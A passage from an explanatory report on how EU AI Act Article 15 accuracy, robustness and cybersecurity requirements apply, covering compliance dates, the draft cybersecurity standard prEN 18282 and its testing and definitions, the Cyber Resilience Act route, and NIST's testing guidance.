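| Kind of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

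Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate topics on which the Commission has requested standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is the furthest along of the three. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), comes from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The listing by Germany's standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of public comment. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project, and DIN gives the same date for the accuracy project.

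The cybersecurity draft defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as Raff and colleagues do. Its testing chapter has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing (in which people act as attackers) and acceptance criteria. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate, but its introduction states that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack.

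The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which wouldn't cover many changes that phishers and other attackers make. Its broader definition of model evasion has no limit on the size of the change, and it defines indirect prompt injection separately. A company that tested only small changes would therefore leave out attacks that the draft describes.

Companies may also be able to show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A product that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as its EU declaration of conformity covers them.

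A benchmark score can support a company's case under Article 15, but the article sets no score that would be enough. The draft's introduction, scope and definitions don't set one either.

### NIST's guidance on testing

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations measure performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, evaluate security and resilience, and document how far the results apply elsewhere. A benchmark score can be part of that evidence, but the framework sets no passing score and doesn't treat a benchmark result as sufficient. To follow it, a company using the screening models would have to test them with realistic uploads and its actual number of reviewers.

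Last Week in AI (2026), a security news digest, reports that NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which extends the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems.
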